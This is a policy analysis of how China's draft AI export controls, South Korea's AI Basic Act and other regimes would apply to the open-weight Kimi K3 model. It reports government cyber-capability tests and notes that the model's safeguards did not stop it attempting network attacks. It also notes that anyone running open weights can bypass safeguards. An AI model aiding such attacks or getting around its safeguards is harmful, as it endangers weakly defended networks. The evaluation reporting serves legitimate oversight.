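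The draft sets unusually exact capability thresholds for AI agents. One covers technology that can break a job into at least 20 steps, with at least 80% accuracy in the breakdown and 90% success on the steps. Whether an agent meets them still depends on which jobs the tester chooses. An agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time, independently of the others, would complete all 20 only about 12% of the time, so it might meet the threshold and still fail most of the long tasks a buyer would want it for.

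AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not giving foreigners access to them through an API. The US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by contrast, treated such access as an export.

The draft rules are least strict for open-weight models, which a government can never recall once they are released. Technology that is already public would be exempt. For new open-source releases, Xinhua's report on the draft (2026) describes automatic licences that allow an export almost as soon as the company reports it. Officials would have a record of the release but no real opportunity to stop it. The ministry wants to encourage open-source development, which conflicts with its stated aim of keeping dangerous technology from spreading.

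Companies must already register covered exports while the draft is under review. They mainly report the buyer and seller, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price. These items do not include training compute or test scores, so the company presumably decides for itself whether its model passes a threshold. *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then went ahead with their open-source releases and foreign licences. The ministry has also promised reporters that it will take technologies off the control list once they are no longer advanced. This fits a policy of protecting a lead, but it could also lift controls on outdated models that are still dangerous.

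### South Korea's controls on services

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market. Its safety duties cover systems that were trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, use the most advanced technology, and could seriously and widely affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. A system must meet all three conditions, whereas China's draft requires a model to meet only one of its tests. A distilled model with dangerous abilities could therefore avoid the Korean safety duties if its training compute fell below the threshold.

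The Act deals more directly with the problem of reaching a foreign company. A developer with no Korean office must appoint a local representative if it passes any of three thresholds: 1 trillion won in total annual revenue, 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or a million daily users in Korea. The representative serves as a contact for officials and must submit the company's safety documents. These thresholds identify companies with enough business to have a reason to cooperate, and don't measure danger. This is probably the best use of revenue and user triggers across borders.

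However, a company that fails to appoint a representative faces a fine of at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A large foreign developer would comply to protect its reputation and keep its Korean customers, but a developer that only publishes model parameters for others to download might have no Korean revenue and no way to count its users.

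### Kimi K3 under every trigger

On 16 July 2026, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters according to the company's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. Moonshot planned to publish the parameters by 27 July. Until it did, foreigners could use the model but not download it.

Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI used this interval to test Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after the release. It shows that foreign governments can test a model quickly without help from its home government. But if the two bodies had found a catastrophic ability, they could only have asked Moonshot or Beijing to keep the parameters private.

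The results were reassuring about the most serious attacks. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall on a benchmark of turning known software flaws into working attacks, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 never achieved the most complete kind of attack in 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20. Kimi K3's true success rate is therefore probably below about 7%, compared with about 34% to 64% for the American models, so chance cannot explain the gap.

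Kimi K3 could still attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone gave it initial access and told it to. The simulated network had no active defenders, so real attacks would be harder. The institutes also found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The model would probably not meet OpenAI's "High" threshold, which concerns reasonably well-defended targets, but it might well meet a threshold for helping novice criminals.

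Private testers could check the institutes' findings. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3 was a much more reliable attacker than Z.ai's GLM-5.2, but solved nothing in a harder set of tasks. Such independent checks are the strongest argument for capability triggers across borders. Yuyuan Tantian similarly argues that testing a model costs far less than training one, so many more institutions can judge its risks. That is true of open-weight models, but testing a closed model depends more on the developer's permission than on cost.

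Publishing a model's weights also limits how long a reassuring test result remains valid. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, finished about three weeks after that model's release, CAISI (2026) compared the model's hacking ability to that of Claude Opus 4.6 from February. It also warned that anyone who runs an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they were in the tests. Anyone with a copy can also add better tools and more training. A test at release therefore gives a minimum, not a maximum, for what the model might later do. CAISI published both assessments, which concern Chinese models, in July, although the administration had reportedly told it in June to stop publishing such work.

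The other triggers depend much more on what Moonshot chooses to disclose. The published files reveal Kimi K3's design but not how much text it was trained on. Suppose, for illustration, that it uses 50 billion parameters for each token, as a mixture-of-experts model might, and was trained on 30 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the European threshold. Counting all 2.8 trillion parameters gives about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, well above the American one. A foreign government would have to decide which parameters to count before it could accuse Moonshot of noncompliance.

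It would also have to ask where the training text came from. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason Kimi K3 does worse at hacking than at other tasks. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on another model's answers, the compute used to generate them would usually count toward Kimi K3's total under the Commission's guidelines. With a total of 9 × 10^24, an extra 10^24 would be enough to reach the threshold. Only Moonshot, and perhaps the company whose model supplied the answers, could know the amount.

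A run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP would cost about $3 million at the estimated 2026 price, but Moonshot's total spending can hardly be estimated from that figure, because the published model doesn't show what was spent on salaries, data and failed experiments. Moonshot does not appear to publish full accounts, so a foreign government could not easily show that it had passed California's $500 million revenue threshold or the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion spending threshold. Even if Moonshot had passed them, both laws also require a run above 10^26 FLOP, so the outcome would again depend on how compute is counted.

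Finding a model's users is easier than counting them. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot's licence requires some companies that offer the model as a service to sign a separate agreement, so Moonshot should know the model's largest hosts. The licence also requires products above certain user or revenue thresholds to display Moonshot's branding, so Moonshot has to find out how much business foreign firms do with its model, as a regulator would. Neither Moonshot nor a regulator can see private copies of the model.

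The European Commission could designate Kimi K3 under Annex XIII, whose first listed criterion is the number of parameters. But it would have to argue that the model, though far behind the leaders in hacking, matches the most advanced models overall or has an equivalent impact. The Act requires a developer outside the EU to appoint a representative there unless its model is open-source and poses no systemic risk. Moonshot probably would not qualify for this exemption, because the Commission's guidelines exclude licences that restrict use above a certain number of users or require separate commercial agreements. The US framework for voluntary reviews does not cover open-weight models.

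Under any trigger, a penalty imposed after an open-weight model is published falls on the company but does not remove the copies already released. A government could fine Moonshot's local business, tell cloud companies to stop hosting Kimi K3, or ban the model from official computers. These steps would reduce ordinary use but would not affect a criminal who had already downloaded a copy. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that nobody can practically contain an open-weight model once it is public.

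China's draft does not change this for Kimi K3 itself, which exceeds the 2-trillion-parameter limit but is exempt because its open version was public before October. Its successor is a better test of the new rules. On 23 October, a week after the draft appeared, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish its parameters on 4 November. Franzen reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026) that the new model outscored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an independent index of general ability and that software security is among its strengths. Moonshot made it by giving Kimi K3 more post-training, so the July assessment no longer shows how well the company's best model can hack. Other developers can also add post-training to their own copies of Kimi K3 without telling any government.
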